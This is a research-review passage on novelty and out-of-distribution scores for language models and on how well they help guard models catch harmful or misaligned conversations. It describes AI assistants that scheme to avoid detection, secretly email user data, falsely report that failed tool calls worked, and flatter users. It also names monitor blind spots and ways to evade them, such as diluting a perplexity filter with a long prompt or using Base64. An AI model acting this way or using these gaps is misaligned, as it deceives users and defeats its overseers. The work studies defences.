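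Their own method trains the model to output an "answerable" or "unanswerable" marker before it replies. The share of questions the model rightly answered or declined rose from 56.7% to 86.3% on their benchmark, but the share was only 56.8% and 55.4% on two others, where about half the questions are unanswerable. *CLIP-UP* (2025) gives a chat model a signal computed from CLIP's vectors for the picture and the question, and scored no better on those two, at 55.4% and 51.2%. Detectors trained on one kind of outlier also did poorly on other kinds.

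He and Chen also found that a small classifier could spot the unanswerable questions in Miyai and colleagues' benchmark with 90% accuracy from the text alone. This matters little for testing a chat model that never trained on the benchmark, but a detector trained on such questions could learn to recognize the researchers' edits.

### A new problem or a new reference set

For images, most of the old problem remains. MCM is the MSP with different logits, and Miller and colleagues argue that the assumption of a closed set of classes has only moved from the training data to the list of class names. Most of the earlier benchmarks also tested for unfamiliar classes, even if their papers described the task in terms of distributions. The training set used to be both what the network learned from and the definition of what counted as normal. Now the network is pretrained, and the user defines what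 is normal by typing a list of classes.

The separation has a drawback, because a list of class names doesn't show whether the model can classify a given image correctly. Noda and colleagues' satellite photographs of listed classes count as normal under the new definition, although CLIP mislabelled most of them. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system to detect when it was performing badly, and a perfect detector of unlisted classes would miss CLIP's errors on these photographs.

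Unanswerable questions differ more from the original problem. A photograph of a street and a question about a car may each resemble thousands of training examples, but the question can't be answered because the street has no car in it. Miyai and colleagues call the task an extension of OOD detection, but acknowledge that it concerns mismatches between picture, question and options rather than distributions. The task also has other origins. *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) already discussed a flurry of papers on such questions before chat models that accept pictures existed. So it is fairer to say that OOD researchers moved to a neighbouring problem than that their own problem turned into it.

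### Choosing a reference set for a language model

Developers of a language model must also choose what counts as normal, but they have no list of class names to define it. They could use a description of the model's task, a sample of conversations they trust, or the model's pretraining data. For example, a bank's trusted sample for its customer-service chatbot might be last year's conversations, all in English.

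| Message | Compared with the task | Compared with the trusted sample | Compared with the pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mortgage question in Welsh | Normal | Outlier | Normal |
| A request for a love poem | Outlier | Outlier | Normal |
| A string of random characters | Outlier | Outlier | Outlier |

The task description is the closest equivalent of CLIP's class names. The bank can write it in a sentence and change it at any time, but something, probably another language model with its own weaknesses, has to judge whether each message fits. That check would also accept the Welsh question even if the chatbot's Welsh were poor, just as a check against class names accepts the satellite photographs.

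With a trusted sample, no one has to describe what counts as normal, and the older distance scores can use the sample directly. They would flag the Welsh question, which is useful if the chatbot handles Welsh badly and a false alarm if it doesn't. Everything in the sample also counts as normal, including any fraud that went unnoticed last year.

Comparing inputs with the pretraining data comes closest to the original meaning of "out of distribution", but it is the least useful of the three comparisons here. Web text includes poems, Welsh and instructions for fraud, so almost anything a customer types would resemble some of it. The comparison might still help find inputs the model can't process well, such as the random characters.

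The bank can combine a task description with a sample because its chatbot has a narrow job. A general-purpose assistant is supposed to write poems and answer in Welsh, so its developers can't define normal use by topic or language. They have to decide which conversations to trust and how many unusual but harmless requests they are willing to flag.

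## The view that the old scores carried over to language models

An engineer with a sample of trusted conversations can score a new message with almost the same formula that Lee and colleagues applied to images in 2018. Feng and colleagues use such distance scores to look for harmful conversations. They could draw on several years of work that had already adapted the scores to detect unusual text, some of it by the same researchers who had worked on images. The MSP was worse at detecting unusual text, but it was also used in 2016 to find a classifier's mistakes, and that use led to scores for detecting wrong answers.

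### Relative Mahalanobis distance

The plain Mahalanobis distance can lose a difference in a few features among hundreds of irrelevant ones, a weakness that Li and colleagues later measured. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, tried to remove the irrelevant part by subtraction. Like Lee and colleagues, they fit a Gaussian cloud to each class. They then fit one more cloud to all the training data, ignoring the labels, and subtract the distance d₀² to this background cloud:

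RMD(x) = min over classes c of [d²(x, c) − d₀²(x)]

Jie Ren had also led the 2019 work on likelihood ratios, which subtracted a background model's score in the same way.

Suppose two classes differ in only one feature, which averages −3 in one class and 3 in the other, with a variance of 1 within each. They share 100 other features, all with mean 0 and variance 1. An outlier has the value 0 on the first feature and typical values on the rest. Its squared distance to the nearest class averages 9 + 100 = 109, compared with 101 for a normal input. But the sum over the shared features has a standard deviation of about 14, so the outlier has a larger distance than a normal input only about 65% of the time. The shared features cancel in the relative distance because they add the same amount to both terms. The first feature has a variance of 10 over both classes together, so the outlier scores 9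 − 0 = 9, while a normal input at 3 scores 0 − 0.9 = −0.9.

The cancellation can hide extreme inputs. A value of 10 on one of the shared features is extremely unusual, but it adds 100 to both terms, so the relative distance doesn't change. The method therefore suits near-OOD inputs, which were its target.

In a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, Ren and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images differed from normal ones mainly along the 120 directions in which the features vary most. The relative distance raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. They also tested it on CLINC, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant. With a BERT model that had not been trained on the task, it raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar requests from 75.5% to 92.0%. After they fine-tuned BERT by training it further on the known requests, the plain distance reached 97.9%, the relative distance 97.6% and the MSP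 97.0%. The relative distance thus helped most with a general model that had not been adapted to the task, as is usual with a chatbot.

### Anthropic's detector for harmful prompts

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic trained an early assistant. Crowdworkers chose between pairs of responses, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the assistant was trained to produce responses that this model rated highly. This training taught the assistant to turn down harmful requests in conversation. Stanislav Fort, who had worked on the relative Mahalanobis distance, co-wrote the paper, and one section describes using a version of that distance to reject harmful prompts.

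The abstract lists this work among the paper's "peripheral analyses", and the section presents it as an alternative to the main approach, in which a developer could prevent some harm by filtering requests without relying on the assistant to refuse them. Bai and colleagues suggest that the same kind of filter could keep a coding assistant from answering questions on other topics.

Crowdworkers wrote two sets of prompts. In the helpful set, they asked for help with text-based tasks such as answering questions, editing documents or discussing plans. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery. The detector uses only the helpful set. It runs each prompt through the language model, takes the activations at one layer, and computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ.

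These prompts have no classes, so the original relative distance can't work. With a single class, the class cloud and the background cloud would be the same and every score would be zero. Bai and colleagues instead subtract a distance computed with Σ_diag, which keeps the variance of each activation but drops all the correlations between activations:

score(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) − (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_diag⁻¹ (x − μ)

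They call this the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance. For example, if two activations have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally unusual when each activation is considered separately, so the subtracted term is 8 for both. The full distance is about 4.2 for (2, 2), which fits the positive correlation, and 80 for (2, −2), which doesn't. The scores are therefore about −3.8 and 72. A high score indicates an unusual combination of activations more than unusual individual values.

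The simplified relative distance beat the plain one at every layer of every model Bai and colleagues tried. Larger models gave better results, and in the large ones the middle layers worked best. The researchers then tried outlier exposure with only ten harmful prompts. They left the language model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its activations to separate these prompts from the helpful ones, copying the ten until the two groups were the same size.

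| Detector | Model size (parameters) | Harmful examples used | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified relative distance | 52 billion | 0 | about 85% |
| Linear classifier | 13 million | 10 | 86% |
| Linear classifier | 52 billion | 10 | 94% |

With ten examples, a model 4,000 times smaller did about as well as the largest model did with none. This is a strong reason to collect a few examples of whatever one wants to catch. But the ten came from the same crowdworker project as the test prompts, so the 94% result doesn't show how well the classifier would do on a kind of harm missing from the ten.

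For Bai and colleagues, the advantage of the distance score is that it doesn't depend on any particular harmful content, so it can also flag other departures from the helpful data. Their figures cover only harmful prompts, however, and don't show whether this broader use works. The helpful and harmful prompts also came from different assignments. People trying to provoke a model may write differently from people who want help, so some of the 85% may reflect style. Even if the 85% is taken at face value, the score would rate a random harmful prompt as more ordinary than a random helpful one about 15% of the time.

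### Selective generation

Models that write summaries or translations have no classes, but they do assign a probability to each token they write. The natural counterpart of the MSP is perplexity, which is low when the model was confident in its own output y₁ … y_T for an input x:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, compared perplexity with distance scores on a model they fine-tuned to summarise BBC news articles. They averaged each text's activation vectors over its tokens, then fit one Gaussian to the averages for BBC articles or their summaries and a background Gaussian to the averages for general web text. The table gives AUROC for scores computed from the model's output.

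| Source of the unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 42.4% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 66.5% | 93.3% | 96.2% |
| Reddit stories | 90.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |
| Chat dialogues | 85.1% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on the CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model tended to be more confident in its summaries of them than in its summaries of BBC articles. One common failure was to summarise a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

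A model trained on BBC articles can often summarise other news, so refusing every unfamiliar text would be wasteful. Ren and colleagues proposed selective generation, in which the system predicts the quality of each output and withholds those it expects to be worst. They asked people to rate 100 summaries from each of four sources on a scale from 1 to 5, then used Kendall's τ to compare each score's ranking of the summaries with the ranking from people's ratings. Kendall's τ is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

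| Score | τ, BBC articles only | τ, all four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and distance combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

The combined score is the sum of the two scores' percentile ranks. The distance barely predicts which BBC articles the model summarises badly. Perplexity does predict this, but on chat dialogues alone its τ fell to 0.068. This result fits well with Li and colleagues' later distinction between doubt about the answer and doubt about the input, and a system that has to predict bad output needs to measure both.

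As Ren and colleagues withheld a growing share of summaries, they removed those of Reddit stories and chat dialogues first and kept nearly all BBC and CNN summaries until they were withholding about 30% of the total. In a similar test on translation, no score distinguished legal texts from the training data, and the relative distance on the input had an AUROC of 38.9%. Selecting by the combined score kept these texts longest, which was correct because the model translated them well. The legal texts shared more vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did.

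### Before and after fine-tuning

Before 2023, text detectors usually started from a model fine-tuned on the normal data. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) instead used pretrained RoBERTa without fine-tuning. They took newsgroup posts as the normal data and measured how far texts from seven other datasets, such as film reviews and image captions, were from them. With the threshold set to accept 95% of newsgroup posts, the detector using Mahalanobis distance accepted none of the outliers from six of the datasets and 1.2% from the seventh. For one of the six, the best fine-tuned model accepted 24.8%.

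Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa failed to detect outliers from the same source as the normal data. Uppaal and colleagues split news stories by topic, treating some topics as normal and the rest as outliers. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC was 55.0% without fine-tuning and 87.7% with it. Their plots of the activations suggest that a pretrained model puts each source of text into its own cluster, which makes other sources easy to spot and new topics within a source hard to spot. Fine-tuning splits the cluster by class, so new topics stand out more, but texts from other sources can land among the known classes.

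In *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the same trade-off on a larger set of tests. The table shows average AUROC.

| Score | Known classes, new source | New classes, same source |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 65.5% | 77.8% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 72.3% | 88.5% |
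| Mahalanobis, plain RoBERTa | 93.3% | 74.2% |

Chen and colleagues used two collections of film reviews that averaged 230 and 19 tokens, so a detector could tell them apart by length alone. When they tested the activations during fine-tuning, they found that information about sentence length faded as detection got worse. The near-perfect results of plain pretrained models therefore probably come partly from surface features like length. Differences in these features matter only if they also make the model's answers worse, though Chen and colleagues point out that accuracy often does drop on text from a new source. Their remedy is to put the distances from the plain and fine-tuned models on the same scale and average them.

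Larger models weakened the trade-off. In *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA, a family of openly available language models, without fine-tuning. They compared Mahalanobis distance with cosine distance, which depends only on the direction of a vector, using the activations at the last token of a message. LLaMA has no built-in classes, so they calculated MSP from the probability of the first token of each class name, such as "posi" for "positive". The table gives AUROC for the smallest and largest models, which have 7 billion and 65 billion parameters.

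| Normal data and outliers | Cosine, 7B | Cosine, 65B | MSP, 7B | MSP, 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, other datasets | 99.8% | 99.9% | 44.1% | 61.6% |
| Banking requests, new kinds | 89.1% | 95.6% | 72.0% | 82.3% |
| Travel requests, new kinds | 88.7% | 97.6% | 58.4% | 73.9% |

With the threshold set to accept 95% of the known banking requests, the largest model accepted 20% of the new kinds of request, and the smallest accepted 59%. Liu and colleagues also found that fine-tuning improved the detection of new kinds, especially when they trained the model to write the label as text. They attribute the good results of cosine distance to LLaMA's vectors spreading out in all directions, whereas those of BERT and its relatives crowd into a narrow cone. The weak MSP results are less surprising, since nobody had trained these models to answer with a class name.

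### Long texts and lost averages

Most of these methods reduce a text to one vector, often by averaging over its tokens, and averaging can remove the difference between normal texts and outliers. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with texts of two tokens, each with two features. In normal texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In the outliers, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text have an average close to (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate them.

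AP-OOD replaces the plain average with several weighted ones. It learns a set of directions from normal texts, and for each direction it computes an average that gives more weight to the tokens that match that direction. It then measures how far each weighted average lies from the corresponding average over the whole training set. With equal weights and as many directions as features, the formula reduces to the Mahalanobis distance.

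On the BBC summarisation model, AP-OOD accepted 4.7% of outliers when it accepted 95% of normal articles, compared with 27.8% for the best earlier method that used no outlier data. The relative distance isn't part of that comparison because it needs extra web text, but AP-OOD also did better when both could use such text. On translation, the share of accepted outliers fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%, which is still too high for a useful filter.

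Perplexity was also unpredictable in the translation tests. Hofmann and colleagues got an AUROC of 91.3% with it on texts about information technology, while Ren and colleagues had got 34.3%, worse than guessing, on the same kind of texts in 2022. Both teams trained a translation model of the same basic design on the same collection of English and French sentences, though with different training settings. A score that varies this much is hard to rely on without outliers to check it against.

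Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models to future work, partly because it is unclear what should count as normal for them. A 2024 survey, *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, describes detection as feasible mainly when the model has a specific task.

### From misclassified images to wrong answers

Hendrycks and Gimpel had also used the MSP to separate a classifier's correct answers from its mistakes. A language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary, much as a classifier chooses a label, so the same idea applies to its factual errors. Researchers call a fluent but false answer a hallucination.

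Token probabilities mix uncertainty about an answer's wording with uncertainty about its meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023 to separate the two, and Farquhar and colleagues applied it to hallucinations in 2024. The method samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups. If a model is asked for Australia's capital five times and names Canberra each time in different wording, the entropy over the exact wordings is 1.61, the highest possible for five answers, but the semantic entropy is 0. If three answers name Canberra, one Sydney and one Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 0.95. The method can't detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

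Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, took two recent image scores and applied them to each token of an answer. The better one usually was a measure of how close the model was to choosing a different token. Each token in the vocabulary has a weight vector w, which the final layer uses to compute its logit. The distance from the model's features to the point where token c would overtake the chosen token ĉ is roughly

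D(c) = |z_ĉ − z_c| / ‖w_ĉ − w_c‖

where the z are logits. The score averages this over the most likely alternatives, divides by the size of the feature vector, and then averages over all the tokens of the answer. A low value suggests a mistake. The score is a close relative of ODIN at high temperatures.

Two things had to change when the scores moved from image models to language models. The original scores use the average features of the training data, which outsiders can't compute for a language model. When Liu and colleagues estimated that average from a set of practice questions, one of their scores had an AUROC of 62.8%, slightly below the 63.2% of plain perplexity. Replacing the average with the point at which all tokens have equal logits raised it to 66.1%. The second change was to compare only the 1,000 most likely tokens, because most of the hundred thousand or more tokens in the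 vocabulary are never plausible. This raised the boundary score from 68.2% to 69.2% in one test.

The table gives AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers. The Llama model has 3 billion parameters and the Qwen model has 7 billion. Semantic entropy used three sampled answers per question.

| Score | Llama, common sense | Llama, school maths | Qwen, common sense | Qwen, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
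| Perplexity | 63.2% | 69.6% | 61.9% | 71.5% |
| MSP | 66.0% | 73.9% | 49.9% | 50.0% |
| Semantic entropy | 60.6% | 64.4% | 59.1% | 66.8% |
| Boundary score | 69.2% | 76.4% | 72.5% | 77.2% |

Hendrycks and Gimpel got between 87% and 97% on images with the plain MSP, so the idea carried over better than the performance. The MSP was no better than guessing for Qwen. Semantic entropy did poorly on these questions, partly because the models reason step by step and two correct solutions can use different steps. Liu and colleagues note that semantic entropy works better on short factual questions, where their own scores lose much of their advantage.

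These scores need no examples of correct answers, so they measure doubt rather than distance from a reference set. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) brings back the reference set, using the entropies of the model's token probabilities over many answers that a separate judge has marked as sound. A statistical test then checks whether the entropies in a new answer could have come from the same distribution. The method needs no extra queries to the model, and it works with any definition of hallucination because the judge supplies the definition. A false answer that the model gives with normal confidence would still pass. Common misconceptions are a likely source of such answers, and on a set of questions chosen to elicit them, the best score Liu and colleagues tested reached 68.2%.

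## Whether novelty scores catch failures that trained monitors miss

A guard model learns from labelled examples of harm, so it may miss kinds of harm that nobody labelled. A novelty score needs no such examples and might catch what the guard model misses, but it will also flag harmless conversations that are unusual. The case for using the old scores on language models depends on which effect is larger. Bai and colleagues did not test this in their 2022 experiment.

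### Failures held out of training

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark for this question called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), which is unrelated to the materials benchmark of the same name. Existing guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, are difficult to test because their developers trained them on large collections of harmful conversations, so it is hard to find a failure that is new to them. If researchers did find some, developers would probably train the next version on them, and the benchmark would soon be out of date. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own guard models on a restricted dataset and tested them on failures they had left out.

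The restricted set has 85,164 conversations. The prompts come from the crowdworker collection of Bai and colleagues. A language model wrote the responses, with instructions on how harmful to be, and a second model judged how harmful each one was, which sorted the conversations into safe and unsafe. The seven held-out failures are these:

| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it, and the assistant complies |
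| Missing tools | The assistant calls a function that doesn't exist, or claims that a failed call worked |
| Hidden tool calls | The assistant secretly does something extra, such as emailing the user's data to a third party |
| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with a security hole |
| Scheming | The assistant's written reasoning shows a harmful goal and a plan to avoid detection |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully |
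| Controlling | The assistant subtly steers the user towards harmful actions |

In one of the missing-tools conversations, a user asks for a gym playlist, the function returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. Function calls in the training data always succeed and are labeled "safe", so a guard model can easily learn that function calls are safe.

Feng and colleagues used a language model to check that the held-out behaviours were missing from the training data. It flagged "controlling" behaviour in 7.8% of the guard training conversations it checked and each of the other six behaviours in under 3%. They attribute most of these matches to the language model's mistakes. The web text used for pretraining surely contains all seven behaviours, but Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little because a model learns from its later training which behaviours count as unsafe.

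### Adding a novelty score to a guard model

They tested two main novelty scores. For the Mahalanobis distance, they took the trained guard model's last-layer activations at the final token and fitted a single Gaussian cloud to the safe training conversations. For perplexity, they trained a language model to predict those safe conversations and measured its average perplexity per token on a new one. They then added a novelty score to the guard model's score:

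S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ · S_novelty(x)

Four invented conversations show what the sum does when λ is 0.1.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | −3 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Familiar kind of harm | 4 | 65 | 10.5 |
| Unfamiliar failure | −1 | 95 | 8.5 |
| Harmless but unusual | −3 | 95 | 6.5 |

A guard model with a threshold of 0 would catch only the familiar harm. The combined score with a threshold of 6 also catches the unfamiliar failure, but it flags the harmless conversation.

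The weight λ is the largest value that doesn't reduce the share of familiar harm caught, so choosing it requires no held-out failures. The threshold is the level that 1% of 2,160 safe test conversations exceed, so it depends on only about 22 conversations. The safe test conversations come from the same source as the training data.

### What the novelty scores added

The table gives the share of unsafe conversations caught with a guard model based on the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open Google model.

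| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
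| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven held-out failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The abstract reports a rise in the detection rate from 39% to 45%, but that average includes the familiar harm, which the guard model already caught nine times in ten. On the seven held-out failures alone, the rate rises from 31.3% to 39.2%. This gain is slightly larger, but the monitor still misses three in five of these failures. More than two-fifths of the gain comes from jailbreaks.

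None of the combinations caught even a tenth of the insecure code or of either kind of tool deception. Perplexity misses these failures because it is averaged over the whole conversation. In one test case, the user asks for a pizza and the assistant calls a function that calculates mortgage payments. Only a few tokens are surprising, so the average hardly changes. Perplexity detects flattery better because the flattery runs through the whole response.

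To understand the distance score, Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a guard model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Conversations like those in training lay mostly along one line, from safe to unsafe. Tool deception and insecure code lay far from that line. The distance score brought its largest relative gains on these two categories, but the absolute gains were tiny. For example, the share of insecure code caught rose from 0% to 3.2%.

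The distance score also depended on the labelled examples. With activations from a model not trained as a guard, the combined monitor averaged 40.0% at best, hardly more than the guard alone. The useful distances came from a network already trained to separate safe from unsafe, so this is weak evidence for novelty scores that use no information about harm.

Feng and colleagues also tried an ensemble that took the highest score from five guard models. It caught slightly less than a single guard model because the five gave nearly the same scores.

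### The price in false alarms

The 1% false-alarm rate holds only for safe conversations like those in training. When Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false-alarm rate to 10.9%, and adding the Mahalanobis distance instead raised it to 98.4%.

Adding 20 of the Swahili conversations to the distance score's reference set cut the false-alarm rate to 7.6%, and the score still caught as many failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers can easily remove these false alarms after checking that the conversations are harmless. That is reasonable for a language, which is easy to recognise and sample. But a general assistant receives many kinds of unusual request, and each would cause false alarms until somebody noticed it.

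The gain is also smaller for developers who accept fewer false alarms. The best combination beat the guard model by 12.2 points when the threshold allowed 2% false alarms, but by only 2.3 points when it allowed 0.5%.

### A bigger guard model or a broader one

Feng and colleagues compared novelty scores with using a larger guard model, the more obvious remedy. The table gives the average over all eight test sets.

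| Guard model | Parameters | Guard alone | With both novelty scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 29.3% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 32.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 billion | 36.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 29.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 38.8% | 45.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 40.4% | 40.8% |

The smallest Qwen model with novelty scores slightly beat a Qwen guard model about 20 times its size. This is one of Feng and colleagues' main claims, but it doesn't hold for Gemma, where the smallest model with novelty scores did worse than both larger guard models alone. The scores also added almost nothing to the largest Gemma model. They suspect that its training settings, which they hadn't adjusted for its size, were unsuitable.

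Broadening the training data helped more than adding novelty scores. Feng and colleagues added six of the seven failure types to the guard model's training data and tested it on the seventh. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model caught 51.8% of the held-out type on average, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both novelty scores. Its largest gain was on scheming, where the share caught rose from 37.1% to 81.6%. Broader training also did better for the other five models in the table.

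Part of this gain comes from overlap, since two of the seven types involve deception about tools and training on one helps with the other. Feng and colleagues checked for this and found that variety itself helped with only some failures, so they advise against relying on variety. The experiment is still a problem for their argument, because a commercial guard model has trained on far more kinds of harm than their restricted one. Novelty scores might add less to a commercial model, and they did not try adding the scores to the broader guard models.

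### Other comparisons with trained monitors

Where labelled examples of the harm exist, a trained classifier does better than a novelty score. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on the activations of six language models. A linear classifier trained on safe and unsafe examples had an AUROC between 97.2% and 99.3%, while the Mahalanobis distance, fitted to safe text alone, scored between 75.6% and 91.4%. The paper's own method converts the activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active for any given text. It then measures the distance to the nearest cluster of safe texts, using only the features that are active most often. This raised the AUROC to 93.7% on one model, still below the classifier.

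In one network security test, trained classifiers caught more attacks of unfamiliar kinds than novelty detectors did. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tests detectors of malicious network traffic on six families of attack left out of training. Two standard novelty detectors had AUROCs of 88% and 90%, but at a 1% false alarm rate they caught only 10.5% and 4.6% of the new attacks. Four classifiers trained on the other families caught between 22.8% and 76.2%. A detector with a good AUROC can therefore miss most attacks at the low false alarm rates a monitor needs.

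*MechAudit-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result for a combined monitor. Guo and colleagues collected 40 published methods of attacking language models, five in each of eight categories, and tested a monitor that joins a trained classifier to a Mahalanobis distance fitted to harmless activity. It caught 81.1% of attacks by methods left out of training, with 0.7% false alarms, and 78.1% when they left out a whole category. These rates are much higher than those of Feng and colleagues, but every test case was a deliberate attack, and novelty scores also helped most on jailbreaks in MOOD. The tests also assume that attackers don't try to evade the monitor, although an attacker who knows how a detector works can often find inputs that evade it.

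### A detector that models only safe text

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) use no trained monitor in *Trust The Typical*. They argue that safety should come from understanding what is safe, without listing what is harmful. Their detector, T3, compares each text with about 40,000 safe ones, mostly instructions written for chat assistants.

T3 turns each text into vectors with three embedding models. For each model, it draws a ball around every safe reference text, just large enough to hold that text's nearest neighbours, and records whether the new text lies in any ball and in how many. It also draws a ball around the new text that reaches its nearest neighbours among the other texts under test, and records whether any reference texts lie inside and how many. This gives twelve measurements per text. A density model fitted to safe texts then flags texts with unusual combinations of these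 measurements.

The second pair of measurements accounts for most of the detection performance. Without it, the FPR95 was between 21% and 35% on four test sets. With the second pair alone, it was below 4%. This resembles the 2019 test of Nalisnick and colleagues, which needed batches of images. In a live system where harmful prompts are rare, the batches may differ from those in the benchmarks.

Ganguly and colleagues' abstract reports that T3 produces up to 40 times fewer false positives than specialised safety models. They define FPR95 as the share of safe texts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but several of their figures fit only the opposite definition. On OR-Bench, for example, T3's 22.17% matches 133 of the 600 harmful prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. The figures therefore appear to give the share of harmful texts that pass when 95% of safe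 texts do. If so, they show that T3 misses fewer harmful texts than its rivals at the same 5% false-alarm rate, not that it raises fewer false alarms.

T3's advantage also varies widely. The table compares the better of its two versions with the best of the trained classifiers and commercial moderation services in the same test.

| Harmful texts | FPR95, T3 | FPR95, best trained system |
|---|---|---|
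| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 2.0% | 51.7% |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 3.5% | 10.7% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 15.8% | 66.5% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 58.5% | 36.0% |
| BeaverTails (harmful questions) | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| OR-Bench (safe and harmful prompts from one benchmark) | 22.2% | 14.8% |

In the first two rows, the safe texts are requests to an assistant and the harmful ones are social media posts, so a detector that only recognised social media posts would also do well. OR-Bench is a fairer test because its safe and harmful texts come from the same benchmark, and Llama Guard did better there. Ganguly and colleagues also tried to separate the preferred responses in Bai and colleagues' data from the rejected ones, but every method did about as well as guessing. They attribute this to the data, because the preferred responses also contain plenty of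 toxic text.

In another test, on a collection of harmful and harmless prompts called WildGuardMix, Ganguly and colleagues took the safe half of the test from their usual instruction collections and counted every adversarially worded prompt as harmful, even if the request itself was harmless. They also report nearly constant results across 14 languages, but the safe texts always came from the same collection as the reference set, so a detector that reacted to the language itself could also have scored well. The Swahili result from Feng and colleagues makes that possibility worth taking seriously.

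FPR95 also makes some guard models look worse than they are. A guard model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" has one useful threshold. If that threshold misses the 95% target, the only alternative is to treat every text alike, which gives an FPR95 of 100%. Llama Guard got 100% on most of these tests, but in *HE-Guardrail* (2026), where it ran at its own threshold, it flagged 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts (1.8%).

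### Perplexity filters

*SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks, covers both trained classifiers and detectors that use statistical properties of a prompt. The simplest such property is perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. Some attacks search automatically for a string of tokens that makes a model comply. These strings often look like gibberish, so their perplexity is very high. Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters in 2023.

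A long prompt can hide such a string from the filter. Suppose the filter's language model gives each token of ordinary prose a probability of 1 in 20 and each token of the string 1 in 5,000. Ordinary prose then has a perplexity of 20. Adding a 20-token string to 80 tokens of prose raises the perplexity to about 60, but adding it to 380 tokens raises it to only about 26. Checking short stretches of text separately would reduce this problem, but it wouldn't help with attacks that rely on persuasion or spread a request over several messages, because each message can read like ordinary prose.

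### Using flagged prompts to retrain the guard

A novelty score can also select examples for a trained monitor to learn from. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *AdaptiveGuard* with an Australian toll-road company that runs a customer-service chatbot. They first showed that a guard model can fail when harmful prompts take an unfamiliar form. Llama Guard blocked 72 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but only 12 of the same prompts in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and a few symbols.

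Their own guard model is a version of GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. They trained it on about 19,000 labelled prompts and, following outlier exposure, added 17,176 jailbreaks as known outliers. Its Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearer of two clusters, one of safe prompts and one of unsafe prompts. This score balanced misses and false alarms better than the energy score, a likelihood ratio and an ensemble method. It flagged 95.5% of prompts from ten kinds of attack, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. These figures imply about 33 false alarms among 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%.

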